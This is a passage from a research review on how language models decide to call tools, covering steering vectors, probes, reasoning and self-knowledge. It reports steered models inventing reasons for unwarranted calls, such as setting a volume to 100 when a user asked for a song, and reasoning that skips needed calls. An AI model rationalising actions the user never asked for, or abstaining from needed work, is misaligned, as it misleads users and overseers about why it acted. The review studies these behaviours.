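The researchers also measured how parts of the prompt combine to produce the tool-call default. The table shows the average probability of a tool call on 200 coding tasks, worded with either a neutral verb such as "handle" or a discussion verb.

| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Neutral verb | Discussion verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
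| Role instructions, format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role instructions, filler as long as the tool description, format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions, tool description | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The template creates the tool-call default, and the tool description makes the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. The two kinds of verb differ by 0.54 without the description and by 0.85 with it. With filler text of the same length, they differ by only 0.58, so most of the added sensitivity comes from the content of the description.

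Neutral verbs already lead to a call most of the time, which suggests that action verbs mostly leave this default in place while discussion verbs suppress it. Gong and colleagues tested this inside the model. They split the output of layers 20 to 23 into features, much as sparse autoencoders do with hidden states. Features more active on discussion prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features more active on action prompts, and the most influential ones pushed against the tool-call vector. Switching off five of these, out of about 655,000 features, raised the call rate on discussion prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while switching off five random features from the same layers had almost no effect. The five features therefore suppress calls, but other parts of the model must contribute too, because most discussion prompts still produced no call.

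After layer 24, the model turns this state into the opening of a call. Three attention heads draw more heavily on the format template when the state makes a call more likely. A feature in layer 34 that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions then raises the score of the call token. Setting this feature alone to its level on action prompts produced a call on 37% of discussion prompts.

These results support habit as an explanation for tool calls, alongside familiarity, accessibility and self-assessment. If the format creates a tendency to call a tool and some wordings suppress it, replacing "write" with "discuss" should change the decision. The other three explanations don't predict this change, because the coding task is the same within each pair, so the model is equally familiar with it and equally able to do it. The default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar, except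 that its default is to decline and familiar names suppress it.

The habit depends on whether the request asks for something the tool can do. When the only tool wrote files, requests to "write" code led to a call 100% of the time, and requests to "review" code did so 4% of the time. When the tool submitted reviews instead, the rates were 34% for "write" and 100% for "review". But a tool for writing files can't supply missing knowledge, so it is unclear how much habit matters when a model chooses between its memory and a search.

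### Whether obscure names prompt a search

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) study that choice more directly in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They used questions from PopQA, which records how many page views each subject gets on Wikipedia. Their prompt allowed tools but didn't require them. To find a direction for tool calling, they ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to open a tool call, then subtracted the average hidden state for the bottom tenth from the average for the top tenth.

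Without steering, the small model Qwen3-4B was about as likely to start a call for famous subjects as for obscure ones. On a set of obscure questions, it almost never searched, even though it answered only 29% correctly. Adding the calling direction produced new searches mainly on obscure subjects and raised accuracy to 56%, at about 1.1 searches per question. The hidden states must therefore have contained information related to fame or knowledge, but this information affected the choice only once steering had brought the model closer to calling.

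Google's Gemma-4-E4B called tools much more readily. It searched on 95 of 100 questions about obscure subjects and 69 of 100 about famous ones. Removing the calling direction from its hidden states raised those counts to 99 and 97, which shrank the difference from 26 questions to 2. The researchers conclude that this direction carries the signal that separates known from unknown questions.

However, removing the direction also pushes Gemma towards calling the tool, because its hidden states normally lie on the side that favours answering directly. The difference between famous and obscure subjects would therefore have shrunk anyway as both call rates approached 100%. A better test would hold the hidden states at the point along the direction where the model calls the tool about 60% of the time, then compare famous and obscure subjects. Chen and colleagues held the states at such a point but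 reported only the overall call rate on a mixed set of questions. Page views also measure fame, so Gemma's original pattern could come from familiar names or from access to the answers.

A single direction may not explain every tool call. In an earlier paper by the same team, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user in five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Steering changed how often the models used tools, but the vectors for different tools had little in common, and hidden states just before a call did not consistently align with them.

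Steering can also have side effects. On questions that needed current information, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 59% normally and 47% when the researchers steered it away from searching, though it still made about 1.2 calls per question. Something other than the number of searches must have changed, possibly the prompt, because the steered runs seem to have used a different format.

### What the request alone gives away

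In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC of about 0.999 in three Qwen2.5 models. But the models failed to call a tool in more than 80% of the cases where the probe detected a need. The researchers describe this as an agent that "knows" what to do but doesn't act. However, each request had the same label for every model, so the probe could succeed by recognising the type of request, without any information about what each model could do.

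Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested how much the request alone reveals about which tool is right. For each tool, they averaged a model's hidden states over a few example requests, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On BFCL, a standard test of tool calling, this method identified the right tool 53% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. A small text encoder given only the request, without access to the model or the list of tools, scored 81%. On MetaTool, where the candidate tools resemble one another, the encoder scored 75% and the hidden states 43% to 77%.

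Being able to predict the right tool from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model knows something about itself. A question about tomorrow's weather in Tokyo calls for a weather tool whichever model reads it. And the version of Gemma 3 4B without instruction training wrote the correct tool name only 3% of the time, even though the right tool could be predicted from its hidden states 75% of the time.

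A model's hidden states affect which tool it calls. In eight models, adding the difference between two tools' average hidden states switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases. The method also worked in about half of cases among airline tools that all shared one topic, so the difference contains more than the request's general topic. These results are evidence about how a model matches a request to a tool, but they don't show whether it detects gaps in its own knowledge. To study that, researchers need labels that depend on what each model can do.

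### Calls compared with need

Cheng and colleagues have such labels because they judged whether each model needed a tool by its own results in ten unaided attempts. They gave four models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, then recorded whether each model called the tool. The figures in the table are percentages of all the questions in the set.

| Model and questions | Tool necessary | Missed calls | Needless calls | Total mismatch |
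|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.5 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 40.6 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 52.1 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 26.3 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 31.3 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 27.9 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 |
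| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 27.2 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 32.8 |

In every row except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the model could have had a lower mismatch by making the same choice every time. If Qwen3-8B had never used the calculator, for example, its mismatch on arithmetic would have been 14.5% instead of 41.7%. Never calling isn't necessarily a good policy, though, because missed calls and needless calls count equally toward total mismatch.

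In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed help. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't. Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite on arithmetic, with a rate of 25% when it needed help and 31% when it didn't.

Differences in how readily models call tools by default could explain much of the rest. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.1-8B on only 19%, although Llama needed it almost three times as often. On TruthfulQA, Llama searched slightly more often than Qwen. A model's default readiness to call evidently depends on the tool or the task, which fits Gong and colleagues' results. But Cheng and colleagues did not vary the prompt template, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt format from a real difference in how the models judge each kind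 of question.

### Separate directions for need and action

To find where the mismatch arises, Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes for each model, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. They trained the probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, then tested them on a held-out 30% of the questions.

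The probes' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. MCC is less misleading than accuracy when one outcome is much more common. Qwen3-8B's own tool calls on arithmetic match its need for the tool with an MCC of only 0.22. For most models, the need probe exceeded 0.4 on arithmetic across much of the middle and later layers, but it reached that level in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The action probe exceeded 0.4 across much of the network on both datasets.

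The researchers then compared the two probes' weights using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the weights point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Qwen models, the arithmetic probes partly aligned in the middle layers, but the cosine was close to zero at the last token in the late layers, where the model chooses its next word. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with cosines of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA in its final layer.

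Cheng and colleagues think this explains why information about need doesn't reach the decision to call, but the angle alone can't establish that. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe reads the first number while another reads the second. The probes' weights are at right angles, but the probes give the same score on every question. Different directions can also have similar effects. Kazei found that in Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state along any of three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, made most wrong answers open like refusals.

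### A gap between knowing and doing?

Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For each question, they compared the model's true need for a tool with the need probe's prediction, then compared that prediction with what the model did. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most mismatches occurred when the probe was right but the model acted differently, often even when the probe was very confident. The researchers conclude that the models often recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap".

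The method makes this conclusion likely from the start, because the researchers trained the probe, but not the model's calls, to match the need labels. A model might call its calculator at random and need it only for long sums. A probe could detect the length of a sum in the hidden states and predict need almost perfectly. The two-stage analysis would then attribute nearly every error to the step from knowing to doing, even though the model had never assessed its own ability.

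The tracing also seems to include the questions used to train the probe. For TruthfulQA, that is about 570 questions, few enough for a probe with 4,096 weights to fit perfectly. But results from a later test imply that the Qwen3-8B probe mispredicted need on about 20% of held-out TruthfulQA questions.

Another reason for caution is that probes detected need less accurately on factual questions, whose wording gives fewer clues to their difficulty. The arithmetic set ranges from sums such as 21 + 59 to products such as 867 × 671, so a predictor that sees only the text could learn which types a model tends to get wrong. But the TruthfulQA probe was also trained on only about a fifth as many questions, which could explain some of the difference.

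A text-only predictor trained on the same labels would help to settle this, but Cheng and colleagues did not include one. In other studies, hidden states have sometimes added little beyond such a predictor, as with Kazei's probe for correct answers in Qwen3-1.7B. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that, across different questions, hidden states do not beat every text-only predictor.

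Defining knowledge by what a model states gives nearly the opposite result, with the models failing more at judging whether they need help than at acting on that judgement. Before the models answered each question, Cheng and colleagues also asked them to say yes or no to whether they needed a tool. On arithmetic, these replies matched the true need with an MCC of only 0.07 to 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B said no to every TruthfulQA question. But the models mostly acted in line with their replies, and on arithmetic three of the four did so at least 94% of the time.

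The researchers prefer the probe because models report their internal states poorly and because asking the question changed the decision to call a tool in 18% to 49% of cases. A stated answer is therefore a poor record of the model's ordinary decision. The probe's output, though, is a prediction that researchers computed from the hidden states. The model may never use the same information that way, so the output shouldn't be treated as the model's belief.

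The probe can still be useful for controlling calls. On held-out questions, Cheng and colleagues forced the call token when the probe predicted a need and blocked it otherwise. The table shows the mismatch before and after this guided decoding. The last column shows the mismatch for a model that never calls, calculated from the full sets.

| Model and questions | Before | With guided decoding | Never calling |
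|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Because the model has to follow the probe, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, blocking every call would have achieved most of the improvement. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is more impressive, because neither always calling nor never calling comes close to 14.8%. A developer could use such a probe whether it detects self-knowledge or only the difficulty of the question.

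Guided decoding made tool calls better match the need for them, but Cheng and colleagues did not report whether it improved the final answers. A forced search can return nothing useful, and blocking a search can leave the model to answer a question on its own that it gets right only nine times in ten.

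## Whether reasoning changes the decision

When a model's first token determines whether it calls a tool, the model has no chance to reconsider. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool, and this can run to hundreds of tokens. The reasoning could improve their decisions, or it could mainly justify decisions they would have made anyway.

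A model's reasoning may only justify a choice it has already made. By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the request and every tool description, so its hidden state may already lean strongly towards calling a tool or not calling one. If researchers can predict the choice from that state, and if shifting the state towards the opposite choice makes the model write fluent reasons for it, the reasons seem to follow the choice.

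Reasoning could correct a model's initial decision because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. The model can therefore do in several steps what it couldn't do in one, such as attempting a sum, comparing two facts, or rereading a tool description and noticing that the tool doesn't do what the user wants. The view that reasoning corrects decisions differs most from the view that it only justifies them when the initial decision is wrong, since only correction should reduce the number of those errors.

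### A choice that shows before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call pairs each request with a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response is to call a tool in about 57% of examples, to say that the tools can't help in 17%, to ask for missing information in 14% and to answer directly in 12%. The researchers built the second from BFCL by combining simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool fits.

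Linear probes were trained to predict whether the model would go on to call a tool, using hidden states from nine points between the end of the prompt and the final decision. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. AUROC fell early in the reasoning, at about the 5% point, and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed on more than 80% of requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery at medium and high reasoning effort, but the probes' early predictions for it agreed less well with their final ones.

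To test whether the early state affects the choice, the researchers calculated the average difference between hidden states that preceded calls and those that preceded other replies. They then added or subtracted this difference as the model ran. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice. Each figure is based on 100 examples.

| Model | When2Call, calls stopped | When2Call, calls started | BFCL, calls stopped | BFCL, calls started |
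|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices at all.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the reasoning with and without steering. Their classifications matched for 58 of the When2Call runs in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning included made-up support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user never expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control,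 and it set the volume to 100.

When steering stopped the model from calling a tool, its reasoning more often became long and hesitant. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much, expressed doubt about whether the city name needed a state after it, and finally asked for more information.

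### What an early lean can show

In both benchmarks, the right choice depends largely on whether a listed tool suits the request, which can be determined from the prompt. Suppose 50 of 100 requests have a suitable tool, and a model that reasons carefully calls a tool for 45 of those and for 5 of the rest. A probe that detects only whether a tool fits would predict the calls with an AUROC of 0.90, even if the model had not decided anything before reasoning. The tool-call default that Gong and colleagues traced to the prompt's format would also be present before any reasoning. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the prompt's text would show how much of the early signal comes from tool fit.

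An early lean is also weaker than a decision. Two unrelated predictions that were each "call" 60% of the time would agree on 52% of requests. Agreement of 80% is well above that, but the model could still change course on up to a fifth of requests, though some of those disagreements will be probe errors. The dip early in the reasoning doesn't show that the model became unsure. In the middle of a sentence, the hidden state mostly serves to predict the next word, and the model can still use the earlier state through attention.

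The steering results have a similar limit. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from states before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated, so the steering continued up to the decision. Steering reversed more choices when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it didn't. Reasoning may amplify the effect of early steering, or longer replies may simply be steered at more tokens. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would test whether the early state determines the decision.

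The invented reasons show that a model can rationalise a choice imposed from outside, but not how often it rationalises its own. The judges knew which reply the researchers had steered and in which direction. Ordinary tool calls may also contain some invented default values.

None of this shows that familiarity drives the model's early inclination. Most of the examples depend on what a tool can do, and few depend on what the model knows. For example, "Baby Shark" is a famous song, but that doesn't affect whether a volume control can play it.

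### Fewer unsuitable calls

The best evidence that reasoning changes the decision comes from turning reasoning on and off. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, using a neutral system prompt, a short cautious one and an emphatic one that forbade unsuitable calls. They counted errors where the model called a tool when none of those listed applied, or failed to call one that the request required.

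| System prompt | Unsuitable calls, reasoning off → on | Required calls missed, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 34.4% → 1.9% | 2.8% → 15.7% |
| Neutral | 29.7% → 0.7% | 17.3% → 19.1% |
| Emphatic | 26.0% → 0.4% | 13.8% → 20.2% |

Ke and colleagues describe this as a bias towards abstaining, which trades one error for the other. With the neutral prompt, however, the overall error rate falls from 23.5% to 9.9% if both kinds of request are equally common. A stricter threshold alone could produce this drop only if nearly all the unsuitable calls had been borderline, so reasoning probably helped the model notice that no tool applied.

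The result for the cautious prompt changes if a missed call does four times as much harm as an unsuitable one, as in the earlier worked example. The cautious prompt without reasoning then has the lowest expected loss of all six combinations. Adding reasoning removes nearly all of that prompt's unsuitable calls but makes missed calls more than five times as common.

Ke and colleagues reduced both errors at once by building a detector for each and steering the model only on requests that a detector flagged. On average across six models running without reasoning, this cut unsuitable calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the rate of correct calls on requests that required a tool from 68.9% to 83.1%.

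The same work helps separate an early lean from tool fit. In the set for unsuitable calls, no request has a suitable tool, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the AUROC for predicting an unsuitable call was 0.61 at the end of the prompt and 0.79 at the end of the reasoning. The early figure is far below what Esakkiraja and colleagues found with the same model, which suggests that tool fit accounted for much of their result. But the early AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99 for the 1.7B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. For missed calls, where every request has a required tool, the early AUROC was at least 0.95 for all four sizes. So there is often a lean before the reasoning starts that tool fit can't explain.

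These figures warrant caution for two reasons. Ke and colleagues ran each request eight times and dropped those on which the runs disagreed, though reasoning is most likely to matter for those requests. Unsuitable calls were also so rare with reasoning on that the scores probably rest on very few cases. This makes the results for the 8-billion-parameter version hard to interpret. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.74 over the course of the reasoning, while average precision, which depends more on ranking the rare failures at the top, rose from 0.42 to 0.67.

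*PRIOR* (2026) offers weaker evidence, from training, that reasoning changes the decision. With two of three sets of training examples, the runs that still used tools after reinforcement learning had longer reasoning before their tool calls. This is only a correlation, and harder problems could require both more tool use and more reasoning.

### Eighteen kinds of task

Those tests mainly examined whether any tool applied, while *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, examines whether a model needs a tool that does apply. The researchers built a benchmark called When2Tool from 18 environments, each with its own tools and with easy, medium and hard tasks. Fifteen environments have single-step tasks, and the other three have three-step tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

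| What the model must judge | Environments | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compute this? | Arithmetic, statistics, combinations, matrices, primes, chained arithmetic | 20 + 20 | Multiplying numbers in the billions |
| Does it know this? | Fact lookup, historical years, game rules, hashes, ciphers, chained lookup | Year of the first Moon landing | Year of an invented treaty, the "Accord of Velmorath" |
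| Can it carry this out reliably? | List editing, dates, code, schedules, text patterns, chained code | Output of print(2+3) | Output of a long loop |

Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models solved an average of 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones.

In most of these environments, surface features indicate how hard a problem is. Hard arithmetic has longer numbers, hard matrix problems have more rows, and hard scheduling tasks list more meetings. Hard date questions tend to ask for a day of the week instead of a count of days. Hard knowledge tasks also give clues, because they use invented names or algorithms labelled "custom". An invented name is unfamiliar to the model, and the model has no stored knowledge about it, so these tasks can't separate cue familiarity from stored knowledge. The medium knowledge tasks are more informative because they ask for facts that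 a given model may or may not know, such as the chemical symbol for tin or the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas.

With tools available and no instructions about when to use them, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, almost two per task, although it can solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without tools. Only one of the 15 environments requires two calls per task, so this is clear overuse. Sun and colleagues also cite the 864 calls that Qwen3-1.7B made on easy tasks, but that model solved only 37% of them without tools, so many of those calls were probably justified.

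### Reasoning before acting

Sun and colleagues then told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. The table compares accuracy and total calls on the single-step tasks with and without this instruction.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 2,118 calls | 83.4%, 1,024 calls |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7%, 2,211 calls | 92.0%, 1,589 calls |
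| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5%, 3,708 calls | 31.2%, 2 calls |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1%, 4,377 calls | 47.9%, 0 calls |

The Llama models' performance collapsed with reasoning because they wrote that they intended to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B fell below the score of about 43% that it achieved without tools. It may have judged correctly that it needed help but failed to format the call. These results show the risk of adding a reasoning step to a model that can't combine it with a tool call, but they provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model judge when it needs help.

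The Qwen models are a better test. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls and lost 5.8 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning about tool need is "largely superficial", because a probe on the hidden states sorts tasks by tool need more accurately. But in their results, accuracy was higher with reasoning when the number of calls was nearly equal. When the prompt said that tools were expensive, Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls and got 77.3% of tasks right. When it also had to reason first, it made 1,034 calls and got 85.5% right.

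Part of that gain may come from solving tasks better rather than from deciding better when to seek help. On the chained tasks, reasoning first raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 21% to 56% while its calls fell from 1,180 to 345. This suggests that the model had been using its tools badly and that writing out the steps helped it do the work. Reasoning can also make a tool unnecessary by leading the model to the right answer without it. In the test with pairs of scientists, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made far fewer errors when it reasoned more. A reasoning model may therefore be right to make fewer calls even if it has become no better at assessing itself.

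Reasoning still led Qwen3-14B to skip some tool calls it needed. Under the prompt that described tools as expensive, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones for each call per task that reasoning eliminated. Some gap between easy and hard tasks is inevitable, because a model that skips the tool on a hard task usually gets it wrong. But a model that judged its needs well would have kept most of the calls on hard tasks.

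### A probe and one opening sentence

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states before any reasoning predict which tasks it fails without tools. They trained a linear probe on 900 tasks, using the hidden states of every layer at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on the other 2,250. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. It was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within a single difficulty level, so the probe does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

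Within a level, though, the probe can still recognise the kind of task. If a model decodes Morse code well but can't compute hashes, recognising the kind of task is enough to predict many of its failures. Sun and colleagues partly checked for this by training a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without any information about the model's results. When the two probes controlled Qwen3-4B's calls, the second gave 85.5% accuracy with 0.64 calls per task, and the original gave 88.5% with 0.58. Training on the model's own results therefore seems to add about three points of accuracy, although the original probe also had more training examples. Sun and colleagues accept that the original probe may depend on surface signs of difficulty.

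The probe did worse on ordinary factual questions, which have fewer such signs. On six sets of open-domain questions, including TriviaQA, it scored between 0.68 and 0.80 without retraining, and between 0.64 and 0.84 after training on each set. Seo and colleagues' text encoder scored about as well on other factual questions without access to the model. The claim in the paper's title is therefore best supported on tasks where a reader could often guess the answer from the length of the numbers.

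Sun and colleagues also used the probe to control calls, in a method they call Probe&Prefill. It works in three steps:

- The model reads the prompt as usual, and the probe computes the probability that it needs a tool.
- If the probability is above a threshold, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence saying that it needs a tool. Otherwise, the sentence says that it can solve the task directly.
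- The model continues from that sentence and remains free to contradict it.

Using the probe with a threshold of 0.5 cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, on average across the six models. Qwen3-1.7B lost no accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The probe probably contributed little to that gain, because raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed the model's accuracy or number of calls.

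Probe&Prefill had a modest advantage over reasoning first for the Qwen models, though it needs almost no extra computation. At about 1,025 calls, Qwen3-4B got 84.8% of tasks right with Probe&Prefill and 83.4% with reasoning. Qwen3-14B got 94.1% right with Probe&Prefill, using 1,509 calls, and 92.0% with reasoning, using 1,589.

The method also provides evidence that the text before a decision can change it. For Qwen3-14B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changed only which tasks began with which sentence, yet total calls fell from 2,128 to 347 and accuracy from 94% to 66%. A bad first sentence could therefore commit a model to a bad choice. In Kazei's experiments, forced opening words similarly turned wrong answers into refusals. In both cases, however, the researchers supplied the words. When a model writes its own opening, the words may mostly reflect the choice it was already leaning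 toward.

On the open-domain questions, Probe&Prefill reduced Qwen3-4B's searches by 6% to 56%, depending on the dataset, at similar accuracy. The researchers reported the best threshold for each dataset after testing on at most 250 questions, so accuracy differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the model whether it knows

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early and influential study of whether models can judge their own answers. Researchers have since compared such judgements with hidden-state probes, answer probabilities and the model's later behaviour.

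Sun and colleagues replaced their probe with Qwen3-4B's own assessments and kept the rest of Probe&Prefill the same. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% when the system asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools. Using the model's initial probability of opening a tool call gave 85.6%. When the model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, it gave so many tasks the same score that several cut-offs produced identical results. The probe had learned from 900 labelled outcomes, while the direct question used none, so this comparison shows which method is more useful but doesn't show that the model has information it can't report.

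Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models were given their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave the rating.

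In four models answering without reasoning, confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. The recalibrated probability of the chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. But the verbal ratings were better at predicting whether the model later abstained than whether its answer was correct, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The option probabilities predicted both about equally well on average. Verbal ratings also predicted abstention better than correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on tests ranging from factual questions to very hard expert problems.

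A positive difference could arise even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below some threshold, the rating would predict abstention perfectly and correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. This supports the view that a stated rating partly reflects the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain. A system that searches whenever stated confidence is low may therefore reproduce that tendency, including its mistakes.

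However, all four models that answered without reasoning abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so the choice to abstain isn't arbitrary. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o's abstentions depended mainly on its calibrated confidence, which had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, surface features or a score for how easily relevant knowledge could be retrieved. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o still abstained half the time. These results concern confidence in an answer the model has already chosen, so they don't show what guides a decision to search before answering.

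Turning reasoning on also changes how a model works out its answer, so better confidence ratings from a reasoning model may not mean better self-assessment. A fair test of longer reasoning would use the same model and questions and vary only the amount of reasoning. It would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how often abstentions replace each kind. It should also report accuracy separately, because a model that gets more answers right has less reason to abstain.

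### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

A model that correctly predicts its own success may be relying only on information in the question, as a probe may. Privileged self-knowledge would require information about the model's own states or behaviour that an outsider couldn't get from the input.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference between two sentences both by comparing the probabilities it gave them and by asking it which was better. If a model had privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

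Song and colleagues found that models' answers to questions about grammar only weakly matched the probabilities the same models assigned to the sentences, with correlations no higher than 0.25. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. The same was true when the models had to choose the more likely next word. Most models answered the grammar questions well, so misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain the result. But these tests cover knowledge of language, not whether a model can recall a fact, and the researchers note that larger closed models might behave differently.

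Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more positive results for newer models in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models to predict, without reasoning, features of their own output, such as the fifth word of a reply or the option they would eventually choose in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). This comparison lacks Song and colleagues' control for similarity between models. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it can predict its own word choices by producing its most likely words.

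In one of their experiments, GPT-5.2 answered ethical dilemmas after reasoning, answered them immediately, and predicted without reasoning what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. This suggests that reasoning changed the choices, consistent with the correction account, but that the model had some information about the outcome before reasoning. The predictions may not reflect self-knowledge, because asking a model what it would choose after careful thought may simply prompt a more careful answer. Naphade and colleagues suggest something similar after finding that such questions spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the dilemma.

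*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a task closer to factual knowledge. Earlier researchers had given models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured from hidden states how strongly the stored fact competed with the false one. They sorted these strengths into three bands and asked the models to predict the band for new examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, which seemed to show that they had some access to their own states.

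Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' representations of two names, "France" and "Rome", before the models had processed either in context. These classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time, without any information about the conflict between the two facts. The researchers suspect that the classifiers detect how common each name is. If so, a model's output could seem to reflect how strong its knowledge is when it actually reflects how familiar the names are, much as a familiar question can make people feel that they know the answer.

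They also argue that access alone wouldn't be enough. Every output of a model depends on its hidden states, so a correct report about a hidden state could come from ordinary processing, without the model representing that state as its own. In another test, models reported that researchers had altered their hidden states when a sentence in the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with a topic. The models seemed to detect something unusual but not its cause.

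Song and colleagues' method could be extended to factual knowledge. Researchers could train two copies of a model on different facts about equally obscure people, with every name appearing equally often in both training sets. Each copy would then predict which questions it could answer and which the other could. The names would be equally familiar to both, so if one copy predicted its own successes better than the other copy predicted them, it would have to be using something besides familiarity.

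## How well searching and abstaining fit what models know

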